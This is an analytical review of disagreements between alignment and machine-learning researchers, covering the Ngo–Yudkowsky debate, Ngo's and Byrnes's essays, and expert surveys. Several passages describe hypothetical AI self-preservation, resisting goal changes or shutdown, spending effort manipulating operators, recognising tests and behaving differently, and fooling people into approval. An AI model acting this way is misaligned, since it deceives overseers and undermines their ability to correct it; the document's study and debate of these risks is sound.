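Arguments show which assumptions people rely on when someone disagrees with them, while textbooks and essays show which ones a newcomer could have absorbed. Alignment researchers have left unusually full records of their arguments because they conduct so many in writing, and several have published accounts of why the other side doesn't follow their reasoning.

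### Ngo and Yudkowsky on ideal agents

In September 2021 Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the difficulty of alignment on the chat platform Discord, with Nate Soares as moderator. Yudkowsky's organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, later published the transcripts almost unedited. Both men already knew rationalist writing well.

Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed that aligning an arbitrarily capable AI would be very hard. Ngo hoped that people could first build systems somewhat smarter than themselves and have them do much of the alignment research. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to help that much would already be dangerous. Their discussion of an AI that proves theorems reveals the assumption they didn't share.

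1. Ngo imagined training an AI only to prove theorems. He expected that it could become far better than any person without having goals in the outside world.
2. Yudkowsky replied that people who don't know what two skills have in common will predictably think of them as more separate than they are. He had already given the example of a system that drives red cars. Nobody can make it very good at that and leave it without the basic ability to drive blue ones.
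3. Yudkowsky then conceded that a "shallow" system might prove a famous conjecture by memorizing huge numbers of proof patterns, without becoming dangerous. But he didn't see how a proof would save anyone, and he thought that alignment research had very little in common with producing one.
4. Ngo pointed out that ignorance also has the opposite effect, because people who don't know how abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed. Someone who had never heard of eyes and ears, he said, would assume that anything able to see could also hear.
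5. After a break, Yudkowsky explained that science is more dangerous than theorem proving because scientists have to form hypotheses about the real world and plan experiments. Ngo thought an AI could model the world, and reason about how to affect it, to a small degree or a large one. Yudkowsky replied that the amount mattered less than the machinery needed to do it at all. For someone in the 16th century, making one mRNA vaccine would be about as hard as making a million.

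By the fifth step, Ngo is picturing abilities that training can set separately, while Yudkowsky is picturing one underlying structure that makes many abilities available together. Neither picture follows from anything they had observed. They also drew different lessons from GPT-3, OpenAI's language model and the best-known example at the time. Ngo noted that it could do some reasoning without pursuing goals, which he took as evidence that reasoning doesn't require goals. Yudkowsky thought it had memorized shallow patterns, so he could infer little from its lack of goals about systems that think more deeply. Like Ben with the model's good behavior in the earlier example, he would have expected to see this whichever picture was right.

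Yudkowsky's and Ngo's expectations were much closer when the question was concrete. Yudkowsky recalled that Transformer-XL, a language model trained on passages of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words), had turned out to handle about 4,000. Ngo wasn't surprised by a tenfold increase. Yudkowsky said that, having seen that, he wouldn't be surprised by a hundredfold one, and Ngo said he would be slightly surprised.

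In their second conversation, Ngo asked whether an AI could write excellent plans for people to carry out without itself trying to achieve anything. Yudkowsky replied that the danger was in the plan. He asked Ngo to imagine a time machine that has no mind or desires and produces whatever actions will lead to more paperclips. Its instructions could still kill people. Ngo accepted that for extremely capable systems one has to reason from the task, since nobody can say much about how the system will do it. But he was asking about systems only just capable of research beyond human ability. He asked whether developers could train those to spend 99% of their time on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky answered that if an AI designing microscopic machines spent 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators, the operators would die.

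This answer is based on the ideal agent of decision theory. Yudkowsky argued that a system can't do anything very difficult if its parts keep undoing each other's work, as when a trader sells something for less than they paid and then buys it back. In his view, as training removes this waste, the system becomes more like an agent that maximizes expected utility. Ngo pointed out that people depart from this ideal in many ways, some of which depend on the culture they grew up in. He thought early superhuman AIs might depart from it too, in ways that developers could choose. Yudkowsky replied that the departures already start to shrink in people like Einstein and John von Neumann.

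Ngo thought Yudkowsky's claims "defer too much to one very high-level abstraction". He thought Yudkowsky had made a similar mistake about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI redesigns itself to become more capable. AI had improved enormously without it. Yudkowsky replied that Ngo's impression might be how it feels "from the inside to not get an abstraction". He thought he had been right about what self-improvement could do but had overlooked a more boring route to powerful AI, which came first.

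Six months later, in AXRP's *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), Ngo said that he and Yudkowsky agreed more than readers of the debate might expect. Ngo accepted that it would be very hard to keep a sufficiently intelligent system from treating people as means to its ends. He disagreed about "how tight" the abstraction is, particularly whether it already applies to systems slightly or even significantly better than people at research. Issawiki's *Late 2021 MIRI conversations*, a reader's notes on the debate, similarly describes a dispute about how messy such concepts become when applied to the real world.

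The transcript gives mixed evidence that this was a failure to communicate. At one stage Soares suspected that Ngo had misunderstood and asked him to paraphrase Yudkowsky's argument. Soares said the summary seemed good and that the misunderstanding he had feared probably hadn't happened. Ngo still wasn't persuaded, even though he could state the argument to the satisfaction of someone who believed it.

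After the debate, Ngo tried to turn the difference into predictions in a document that appears in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*. He expected AIs to become superhuman at proving theorems, programming and many kinds of science while remaining much less general than people had thought those tasks required. He guessed that Yudkowsky did not expect this. Yudkowsky commented that he was "pretty fine" with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis before the world ended, but not with one that could design tiny machines for protein-built factories to make.

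On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of Anthropic's AI system Claude. The proof takes up about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a system for checking mathematics, according to *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026). Yudkowsky had allowed for this result in his earlier comment, so it does little to decide between him and Ngo. A reader who knew only the red and blue cars might still count it against him, since an AI has proved a great theorem and nobody has died.

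### What Yudkowsky couldn't or wouldn't explain

Yudkowsky repeatedly said he didn't know how to get his central concepts across. He thought people would need homework exercises, but he hadn't worked out which ones. In one possible exercise, they would try to design an agent that lets its operators switch it off, see the design fail, and try again until they noticed what the failures had in common.

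Yudkowsky also described how he had learned one of these concepts himself. Human intelligence and natural selection had given him two examples of powerful optimization, but he didn't grasp the general idea until he found a third by writing a story about time travel. In the story, history had to be consistent, so events happened, sometimes lethally, in whatever way would bring about the required ending. This is close to Kuhn's account of exemplars. Yudkowsky learned to see a resemblance by working through cases, and stating it to other people didn't make them see it. But one of his three cases was fiction, and a person can learn to see a resemblance that isn't there.

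Yudkowsky kept some of his reasoning secret. When Ngo doubted that Yudkowsky had a compelling account of the key cognitive differences between chimps and humans, Yudkowsky replied that he had good reason not to win debates by correctly listing what systems like GPT-3 lacked. He evidently feared that a correct list would help people build dangerous AI. In Collins's terms this is relational tacit knowledge, which its owner could write down. But Ngo still couldn't examine the reasoning, just as if Yudkowsky had been unable to state it. One reader found Yudkowsky's arguments important but complained that "the nature of the argument is kind of closed off".

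Ngo tried to get around the problem by asking what expected utility theory had successfully predicted in advance. Yudkowsky offered ordinary facts, such as that people want some things more than others, and that if a regulation stops them from making money one way, they look for another. Ngo thought these were too easy. He said we should have learned something surprising about people or animals from a theory strong enough to support such confidence about AI. Yudkowsky answered that there are only two major examples of general optimization, natural selection and humans, so we have to reason as well as we can from what we already know about them. Ngo found the lack of predictions more worrying because there were only two examples. Soares suggested that they might disagree about which observations justify which conclusions. If so, they had different standards for judging theories, which is called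 methodological incommensurability, and explaining utility better wouldn't have helped.

Ngo also said he had a "fairly strong" prior that an AI wouldn't come to model itself without considerable pressure from training, but that he wasn't sure how to argue for it.

### Ngo's two ontologies

In *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, posted on LessWrong on February 24, 2026, Ngo argues that alignment researchers and machine-learning researchers had different ontologies, meaning that they used different sets of concepts to divide up a subject. Three of his examples show what this meant in practice.

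The first is giving an AI an instruction in ordinary language, which he compares to a type error. Programmers get a type error when they supply the wrong kind of thing, such as a word where the program needs a number. In the reinforcement learning of the 2010s, designers set an agent's goal by writing a reward function, and everything else that reached the agent was an observation. A sentence such as "tidy the room" would have been one more observation, like the color of the wall. Someone who proposed just telling the AI what to do would have seemed not to understand the method.

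Ngo complains that machine-learning researchers added the idea of giving a model instructions to their ontology without revising anything else, and that most would give a confused answer if asked why a model obeys. This is his impression, and he doesn't report asking anyone. He acknowledges in a footnote that fine-tuning models to follow instructions helped close the gap. But it did so partly by introducing the idea that a model plays a persona, or character, which he thinks belongs to neither ontology.

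His second example is situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, such as whether someone is testing it. In traditional machine learning, a test example is just another example, and it makes no sense to ask what the network thinks about being tested. But if a network can recognize a test, its score may be a poor guide to how it behaves the rest of the time. An experienced researcher could easily miss the point of a warning about this, because the warning undermines the held-out tests the field relies on.

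Ngo believes that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, began to take situational awareness seriously after the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra gave a talk there, and that this was one of the main reasons he moved into alignment research. If so, one talk was enough to convey the concept to at least one researcher outside alignment. Yet in 2021 Ngo himself had not expected self-modeling, including an AI's knowledge that it is an AI and that people are training it, to arise by accident. So a person could know the alignment ontology well and still doubt that one of its concepts would soon describe real systems.

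The third example is the term "goal misgeneralization", which researchers applied to the agent that learned to go right instead of getting the coin. Ngo objects that "misgeneralization" implies there was a correct way to generalize. Every training level rewarded both rules equally, so nothing in the data made "get the coin" the right one. A defender of the term could answer that the developers' intention makes it right. That seems a reasonable use of the word, as long as everyone remembers that the agent had no access to that intention.

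Ngo concludes that alignment researchers should have paid less attention to machine learning's ontology. He calls it a significant mistake that he, the funder Open Philanthropy and others pushed for engagement with it. He says that translating alignment ideas into machine-learning terms took a lot of work, drew objections that seemed like nitpicking, and sometimes left the translators more confused. He grants that machine-learning researchers are good at getting alignment researchers to be more precise and to connect their work to existing literature. He is also unsure about one translation, Owain Evans's "out-of-context reasoning", in which a model uses information from its training that doesn't appear in the prompt. Putting the idea in machine-learning terms seems to have helped Evans and others run interesting experiments.

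Some of Ngo's readers disagreed with him. He had criticized OpenAI's research on "weak-to-strong generalization", in which a weak model supervises a stronger one, as people may one day have to supervise AIs smarter than themselves. He thought the work stayed stuck in the old ontology. In the comments below the essay, leogao recalled that the framing was deliberate, chosen so that machine-learning researchers could contribute, and agreed that it hadn't worked out. But leogao called the newer ideas about personas, which Ngo admires, unfalsifiable just-so stories, and thought that even typical safety work at AI companies did more good.

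Another commenter guessed that the persona idea had been useful. It holds that a pretrained model contains many possible characters and that fine-tuning makes some of them more likely, which would help explain emergent misalignment. A third worried that the essay would polarize people into groups, and said that the researchers they knew didn't think about scheming in the crude way Ngo described. These people all know the alignment concepts but still disagree. Ngo partly anticipates this, since he thinks much of the alignment community is now where machine learning was in the 2010s, with terms such as "scheming" and "AGI timelines" too vague to think with. But these disagreements involve at least three or four ontologies rather than the two in his title, and the ontologies no longer correspond to what people studied.

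### Byrnes and the drive for approval

In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, published in December 2025, Steven Byrnes looks to human psychology for the unstated assumption behind a clash between two camps. One camp expects powerful AIs to pursue their goals ruthlessly, while the other observes that neither people nor language models usually behave like that. Byrnes is in the first camp, but he thinks it should explain to the second why people are different.

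Byrnes explains this by a mechanism in the brain that he calls Approval Reward. It makes you feel good when someone you are dealing with seems pleased with you, and bad when they seem displeased. He thinks the brain produces the same signals when you only imagine what your friends and idols would think, probably thousands of times a day. In his account, that is why people take pride in following rules when nobody is watching.

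He doesn't expect ordinary reinforcement learning to have this effect. If you secretly pressed a reward button whenever you noticed a robot following the rules, he thinks the robot would learn to want you to notice it following the rules, and would be willing to break them when you weren't looking. Turner expected a more benign result, in which his trash-collecting robot would end up caring about trash.

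Two of Byrnes's six contrasts show how the camps could find each other's claims absurd.

The first concerns changes in values. Most people think it is normal, and often admirable, for someone's values to develop over the years. But an agent that plans ahead and wants to cure cancer has a reason to make sure it still wants to next year, because otherwise the cure may never come. Such an agent judges its desires by what they will achieve, whereas Byrnes argues that people mostly judge theirs by whether the people they admire would be impressed, and those people may well admire an open mind. So when a pessimist says that an AI would resist any change to its goals, some listeners take this as a simple deduction, while others think the pessimist is describing a fanatic.

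The second concerns long-term plans. Byrnes thinks people who save for three months to buy a car usually enjoy the saving, even though it looks like a sacrifice for a later benefit, because they are proud of it and may be telling their friends about it. People are so used to this that they become suspicious of a plan whose first step earns no approval. For instance, many assume that someone who takes a high-paying job to give the money away really wants the money and status. An AI without Approval Reward would take an unpopular first step as readily as a popular one. Pessimists take this for granted, and Byrnes thinks other people find it hard to believe because such an AI is so unlike anyone they know.

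The examples are recognizable, but they are anecdotes, and the brain circuit behind them is a hypothesis. People might also save money out of habit or fear of debt. The account is useful because it implies which systems each camp should be right about. Language models imitate people, so they already show some signs of Approval Reward, and the camps disagree about whether these signs will last. Agents trained by reinforcement learning would have it only if programmers built it in, and Byrnes says that nobody knows how to do that yet. As far as he can tell, the ideal agents studied in agent foundations can't have it at all under the usual assumptions. He thinks this is why people who study those agents and people who rely on human intuition talk past each other.

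One skeptical reader believed it was quite feasible to build sophisticated AIs that aren't ruthless, and thought the history of engineering was a better guide than human psychology. Byrnes replied that they probably disagreed mostly because the reader expected language models to remain the main kind of AI and he didn't. He pointed out that every known way of making an AI superhuman at the board game Go produces a ruthless maximizer. His answer was sensible, but it moved the main point of disagreement from the drive for approval to which kind of AI will matter.

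Another reader wondered whether an AI with Approval Reward might tamper with that reward, or learn to fool people into approving. Byrnes said he had strong concerns about that himself. So two people could agree that future AIs will have such a drive and still disagree about whether those AIs will be safe.

In a footnote, Byrnes compares a language model with human-level general intelligence to a square circle. He says one side of the debate pictures a square that is somehow also a circle, and the other pictures a circle that is somehow also a square, so of course they misunderstand each other. This explanation works only if language models can't reach human-level general intelligence, which is one of the things the two sides would need to argue about.

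### Is inner alignment just generalization error?

Machine-learning readers have almost the opposite complaint to Ngo's. One of them, commenting on a LessWrong post, was infuriated that the safety community had invented its own terms for things that already had names. The commenter had to dig to discover that "inner alignment" mostly meant generalization error and that a "consequentialist agent" was mostly a model-based reinforcement learner. They compared this to trying to stop Rome from conquering the world while doing all the work in "Hebrew instead of Latin".

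The first translation can be checked. One common definition is:

generalization error = average error on new cases − average error on training cases

Some people use the term for the first average alone. Either way, the new cases normally come from the same source as the training cases. Consider three hypothetical agents trained in the mazes where every door was red, all of which reach the door every time in training. The first looks for doors, the second looks for red things, and the third looks for doors but freezes when it meets one of an unfamiliar color.

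| Agent | Error in new mazes with red doors | Error in mazes with blue doors | What it does in mazes with blue doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks for doors | 0% | 0% | Goes to the door |
| Looks for red things | 0% | 100% | Goes efficiently to a red object |
| Freezes at unfamiliar doors | 0% | 100% | Stands still |

On the ordinary definition, all three agents have a generalization error of zero, although one of them has learned the wrong objective. If we include the blue doors, which machine-learning researchers would call a distribution shift, the error appears, but it is the same for the agent that competently pursues the wrong objective as for the agent that does nothing. Describing the problem as generalization error therefore misses a distinction that matters to people who worry about inner alignment. They are worried about the agent that pursues the wrong objective, because a more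 capable version of it would be better at achieving that objective.

Thinking of the problem as one of generalization also helps because it immediately leads people to consider varying the training data, which fixed the coin game. The complaint was only that the terms "mostly" match, which is fair. Another commenter replied similarly that the two ideas are related but not identical, and that people communicate better if they have both.

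The second translation fared worse. A model-based learner chooses actions by predicting their results. The commenter who replied pointed to DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games without planning in this way. DQN estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward it will get if it takes action a in situation s, and chooses the action with the highest Q. It never makes an explicit plan, but it can give up points now to get more later. The commenter thought this was choosing actions for their consequences. The person who had complained thought it was closer to following good rules of thumb, because DQN can't work out the results of an action in a truly new situation.

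By this stage they agreed about how DQN works. They still disagreed about how broadly to use the word "consequentialist", which was a much smaller problem than the one they started with. But Yudkowsky could not have made his argument to Ngo using the proposed translation, because he applied "consequentialist" to plans and to a mindless time machine, neither of which is a reinforcement learner.

Marius Hobbhahn, an alignment researcher, also found that his community was duplicating work. In *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (2022), he reports that he had underestimated how much relevant research universities were already doing. Academics were more interested in technical discussions than in alarming ones, and they responded better when he explained the problem than when he tried to convince them. He recommends more such conversations, whereas Ngo regrets how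 much effort went into them. They may both be right, because Hobbhahn judged the conversations by whether listeners became interested and Ngo by whether the concepts improved.

### Who tells the story

People rarely write about conversations in which everyone understood each other, so we can't use the published cases to estimate how often differences in background cause misunderstanding. Most cases also come from a participant who has a view about who was confused. Ngo, for example, paraphrases the objections of machine-learning researchers and calls them "nitpicky", but the researchers might remember asking for a definition and not getting one. The transcripts of his debate with Yudkowsky are better evidence because both men speak for themselves, though both knew that the institute meant to publish the transcripts.

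Even a careful witness can misjudge what two people disagree about. In the discussion of inner alignment, one person wrote that an AI's goals would need to be "perfectly" aligned, and another objected that parents accept children whose values differ from theirs. A third person explained that the first meant perfect to the last decimal place. The first replied that they hadn't meant that, and that their point was that a child isn't in a position to seize vast power. Without this reply, the third person's explanation would have seemed like a convincing report of the disagreement.

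Yudkowsky thought that Ngo's summaries misplaced his emphasis. Ngo kept describing consequentialism as "the" core idea in Yudkowsky's thinking, and Yudkowsky kept changing this to "a" core idea. Yudkowsky said he talked about consequentialism so much because people got stuck on it, and that he would have been explaining something else if LeCun had been running effective altruism. A transcript may therefore reflect the listener's doubts more than the speaker's assumptions.

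Motives and status could also explain many of these conversations. Yudkowsky suggested that it is comfortable to see an opponent as a weirdo obsessed with one strange concept, because then there is nothing more to understand. The reader who called his argument closed off also observed that many people's jobs and funding depend on the argument being false. Ngo similarly accused machine-learning researchers of motivated reasoning. One could equally say that people who have spent years developing an ontology have a stake in it being superior.

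These explanations make different predictions. If the trouble is conceptual, listeners should have as much difficulty with an unfamiliar idea that threatens nobody's career, and a good explanation should help. If it is motivated, they should follow the harmless idea easily and find fault with the threatening one however well someone explains it. None of these accounts includes that comparison. Asking the listeners directly would also help, as researchers did when they had machine-learning researchers rate introductory readings on AI safety.

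## Surveys and interviews: do views differ by research background?

People who publish arguments about alignment usually have strong opinions about it, but surveys and interviews can also reach researchers who have never written about the subject, and can put the same question to people from several fields. How much the groups differ depends heavily on the question. Alignment researchers differ greatly from other AI researchers over how dangerous AI is, but computer scientists, economists and policy researchers give much the same answers when asked what AI will do by a certain year.

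### What machine-learning researchers object to

In 2022 Vael Gates and Collin Burns asked roughly 28 machine-learning researchers, chosen at random from people with 2021 papers at the field's main conferences, to rate eight short introductions to AI safety. The researchers rated a series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt, himself a machine-learning researcher, highest. An essay by Ajeya Cotra ranked near the bottom, and a talk by Joe Carlsmith ranked last. In their comments, the researchers asked for empirical evidence and complained about speculation, philosophy and an emphasis on fear.

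We would expect this if training in machine learning teaches people what a good argument looks like. But Gates and Burns didn't give the same readings to mathematicians or alignment researchers, so we don't know whether people in other fields have different tastes. One commenter also pointed out that Cotra's and Carlsmith's pieces might be the most direct about the risk of human extinction. Some readers may have disliked the conclusion and blamed the style.

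Gates also interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in February and March 2022. Nearly all had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading conferences. Gates presented two arguments: that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended, and that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. *Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers* (Shermohammed and Gates, 2023) reports that opinion was split on both. 55 people accepted the first argument at some point in the conversation, and 40 never did.

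The common objections were familiar. Some researchers said designers wouldn't write an objective with such dangerous consequences, as LeCun had replied to Russell in 2019. Others expected tests to catch problems before release, thought ordinary progress would solve them, or pointed out that people have alignment problems too. So the assumptions in machine learning's texts also appear in interviews with ordinary researchers. Gates didn't interview a comparison group from another tradition, so we can't tell how distinctive these assumptions are.

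The interviews also suggest that researchers sometimes need little background to accept these arguments. Only 41% of the researchers had heard of AI alignment, and 30 of the 55 who accepted the first argument had not heard of it. A few minutes of explanation was apparently enough for them. Researchers who already knew about alignment were only slightly more likely to accept the argument.

Subfields were harder to compare. In *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates calls the subfield data chaotic and mostly doesn't trust it. The analysts labeled each person's field twice, once from the interview and once from their website and Google Scholar page. Fewer than half of the deep-learning researchers accepted the argument about designers' intentions under the first set of labels, but 65% did under the second. If two reasonable ways of recording background give opposite results, a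 survey that uses only one could easily mislead.

With the second set of labels, people in mathematics or theory were among those more likely to reject the argument. This fits poorly with the idea that mathematical training makes arguments like Russell's easier to accept, although most people who prove theorems about machine learning don't work on agent foundations. Age and sector (university or industry) made little difference. People at higher-ranked universities were more sympathetic to the two arguments, with a correlation of about 0.37 among 67 people. However, Gates did not correct for testing many correlations.

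### Tools and agents

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) compared occupations more directly. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and 111 responded. Most of the safety researchers came from ERA:AI, a Cambridge fellowship program that also funded the study. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, which Field based on common objections in 42 of Gates's interviews.

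Field describes two worldviews, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. People with the first view thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own. They also tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that we could always turn off an AI that behaved badly. People with the second view expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and tended to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. The two groups may disagree partly because they picture different things when they hear "AI".

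The statistics support a weaker conclusion. Field counted two beliefs as linked if their correlation was at least 0.25. At that level, one belief accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Field also looked at which statements went together but didn't test whether people fell into two groups. The same correlations could appear if people were spread along a single scale from relaxed to worried, with most near the middle.

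Field also asked how well people knew certain terms. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals will pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. (Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of it, but in the detailed results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) The share who had at most heard of the term was 58% for "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, and 33% for "the AI alignment problem".

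People can know an idea without knowing the term for it. In the same survey, 43% of respondents had at most heard of "empirical risk minimization", the textbook name for choosing the rule with the lowest average loss on the training examples, though anyone who trains neural networks does roughly this. Similarly, 51% agreed that self-preservation and control drives would emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs, although most barely knew the term for this idea, "instrumental convergence".

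The average answers of the three occupational groups look like this, where 1 means "strongly disagree" and 5 means "strongly agree":

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
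| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

Of the nine statements, the groups disagreed most about whether the risks are overstated and least about self-preservation drives. That is surprising if the divide comes from different expectations about optimization. Perhaps many academics expect such drives but think people will be able to control the systems that have them. They may also take "self-preservation" to mean something milder than safety researchers do.

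But these averages probably come from only seven safety researchers. If seven people give whole-number answers, their average has to be a whole number divided by seven, and all nine of the safety group's averages fit. For example, 1.57 is 11/7, 1.29 is 9/7 and 3.71 is 26/7. The academics' averages fit 55 people and the industry group's fit 14. Field's occupational percentages fit a total of 86 people, eight of them safety researchers, but don't fit the full 111.

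The survey gives fairly good evidence that safety researchers and academics disagree about whether risks are overstated, even with only seven safety researchers. The gap between the groups is 1.70, with a margin of error of about 0.9 if answers vary as much within each group as they do in the whole sample, so chance is an unlikely explanation. On self-preservation, the gap is 0.36, with a margin of about 0.8 under the same assumption. The true gap could be zero or more than a full point, so this is poor evidence that the groups agree. The seven safety researchers, mostly from one fellowship, also may not be typical of alignment researchers.

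### Does reading about safety make people worried?

Respondents who knew AI safety terms were more worried about AI. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of those unfamiliar with it. Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with alignment research than from disagreement with its premises.

The causation could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. Or something else could cause both, such as worried friends or an anxious temperament. AI safety jobs require knowing the terms and attract people who think the danger is real. Only about 20 or 25 respondents knew scalable oversight well, probably including most of the safety researchers, so the comparison may largely be between safety researchers and everyone else.

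The results also depend on who answers the survey. Suppose that 40% of the people Field emailed were worried about AI, and that 15% of them replied, compared with 7% of the rest. The overall response rate would be about 10%, as in the actual survey, but 59% of the respondents would be worried. So the finding that 77% of respondents think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks may not hold for the people who ignored the email. Self-selection can also distort correlations. If people reply because they are worried or because they know the literature, people with neither trait will be missing, and the two traits will seem less closely related than they are.

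Field tested the effect of reading with a small randomized experiment. Respondents rated the nine statements, read a short passage, and rated them again. The software assigned each of them one of four passages:

- an excerpt from "Of Myths and Moonshine", in which Stuart Russell summarizes the alignment problem
- a warning about several technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy
- part of *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI
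- a *WIRED* article about AI misuse that didn't mention AGI or human extinction, for comparison

Respondents became slightly more concerned, but Field found that the readings had no significant effect. Respondents liked Russell's excerpt best. Field sees the small changes as a sign that people's worldviews are robust, and suggests that people may be defensive and find it hard to update their beliefs.

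The experiment was too small to show that. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per passage. If individual changes had a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two passages would have a margin of error of about 0.6 points, so Field could easily have missed an effect of half a point. The reading also took less than five minutes, and if the inferential distance is long, we wouldn't expect one excerpt to change people's views much.

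Gates's interviews lasted about ten times as long, and the researchers could raise objections and get answers. When Gates followed up five or six months later, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. These results suggest that explanation may help, but the researchers were reporting to the person who had tried to explain the problem to them, and there was no control group. A better test would randomly assign researchers to a long conversation about alignment or about something else, and have a stranger ask for their views months later.

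Neither study can separate the effect of a career from the reasons people chose it. That would require asking students what they expect of AI before they choose a field and again after their training, as researchers have done with some other professions.

### Professions that expect the same future

The Forecasting Research Institute has a much larger sample. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its monthly survey of experts on AI's capabilities, adoption and effects. When the survey began in mid-2025, the panel included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. It also includes 60 superforecasters, who have done unusually well in past forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public.

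In the first three rounds, the institute compared the four professions two at a time on every forecast that clearly implied faster or slower progress. Only 32 of the 408 differences were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about 20, and because the comparisons overlap, it is hard to know whether the extra 12 reflect real differences. With groups of this size, the institute would usually have detected a difference of half a standard deviation but could have missed smaller ones. By comparison, safety researchers and academics in Field's survey differed by about 1.4 standard deviations on whether risks are overstated.

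Individual experts still disagreed widely. When asked whether AI would substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous mathematical problems, by 2040, the most confident quarter gave it at least an 81% chance and the least confident quarter gave it 30% or less. An expert's profession would have been little help in guessing which quarter they were in. Levent Alpöge settled the question in November 2026 by proving the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, with Claude's help.

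Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). They found a similar pattern, with differences between the groups that were small compared with the disagreement within them.

The institute had to correct one widely quoted result from the panel, that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed that the survey had actually asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid" at the end of 2030 as the best description of progress so far. Someone who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 23%. So would someone who sees a 23% chance that everyone will call it rapid and a 77% chance that nobody will. The institute changed its wording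 in November 2025 to describe the answers as predicted vote shares. The mistake doesn't affect the other questions, but it shows how easily people can misread an expert's number even with the question in front of them.

The panel's views changed slowly. In April and May 2026 its members again rated AI's likely impact by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade" and 8 a "technology of the century". According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast.

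The next round, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), covered catastrophes. The median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of people by 2100 if progress up to 2030 was slow, and a 10% chance if it was rapid. These results combine all the experts, so they don't show whether the professions also agree about catastrophe.

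### What a forecast leaves out

Forecasts of events may not reveal much about what people expect training to produce. Suppose two experts both give a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe. One thinks there is an 80% chance that powerful systems will develop dangerous goals, but only a 12.5% chance that people will then fail to stop them. The other thinks there is only a 20% chance of dangerous goals, but a 50% chance that people would then fail to stop the systems. Their survey answers would be identical, even though they have nearly opposite views about what training produces. Two people who agree about training could also give very different forecasts because one expects powerful AI in 2030 and the other in 2080.

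Many of the panel's questions have even less to do with optimization. For example, Yudkowsky and Ngo had both allowed for an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis years before there was one, so a forecast about it would not have shown which of them someone agreed with.

It helps to ask for forecasts under stated conditions. Karger and colleagues had people estimate the probability of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and then forecast the economy in each case. If someone's answers are consistent:

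overall forecast = P(slow) × forecast if slow + P(moderate) × forecast if moderate + P(rapid) × forecast if rapid

The researchers could then work out whether people disagreed more about how likely each scenario was or about what would happen in it. On the economy's long-run future, experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do, and less about how soon it would arrive. Alignment researchers could use the same method to ask about a particular model. They could specify how developers trained it and which tests it passed, then ask how likely it is to behave well after a large gain in capability. The answer would give some evidence of the person's view of generalization, which a predicted date for AGI does not.

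The panel's written explanations reveal more about people's assumptions than its numbers do. On catastrophic risk, panelists disagreed partly about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before a very large one happened, which depends mostly on assumptions about institutions. Structured debates between people with opposing forecasts are a more thorough way to look for cruxes.

The panel's categories also don't match research traditions well. Its policy group includes people from the Brookings Institution, the forecasting group Epoch AI and the critical research institute AI Now, whose training may have been very different. It has no separate category for alignment researchers or for people who entered the field through rationalist writing. The panel is therefore good evidence that these four professions expect similar events, but only weak evidence that training doesn't affect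 people's assumptions about optimization.

Forecasts do differ greatly when organizers select people for their concern about AI. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports the views of 59 attendees of a 2026 summit on existential risks. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25%. Their median date for an even chance of AGI was 2033, whereas the expert panel's median was 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century. Different definitions of AGI don't explain this gap. The summit's definition included physical jobs, which the panel's didn't, and several attendees said this made their dates later.

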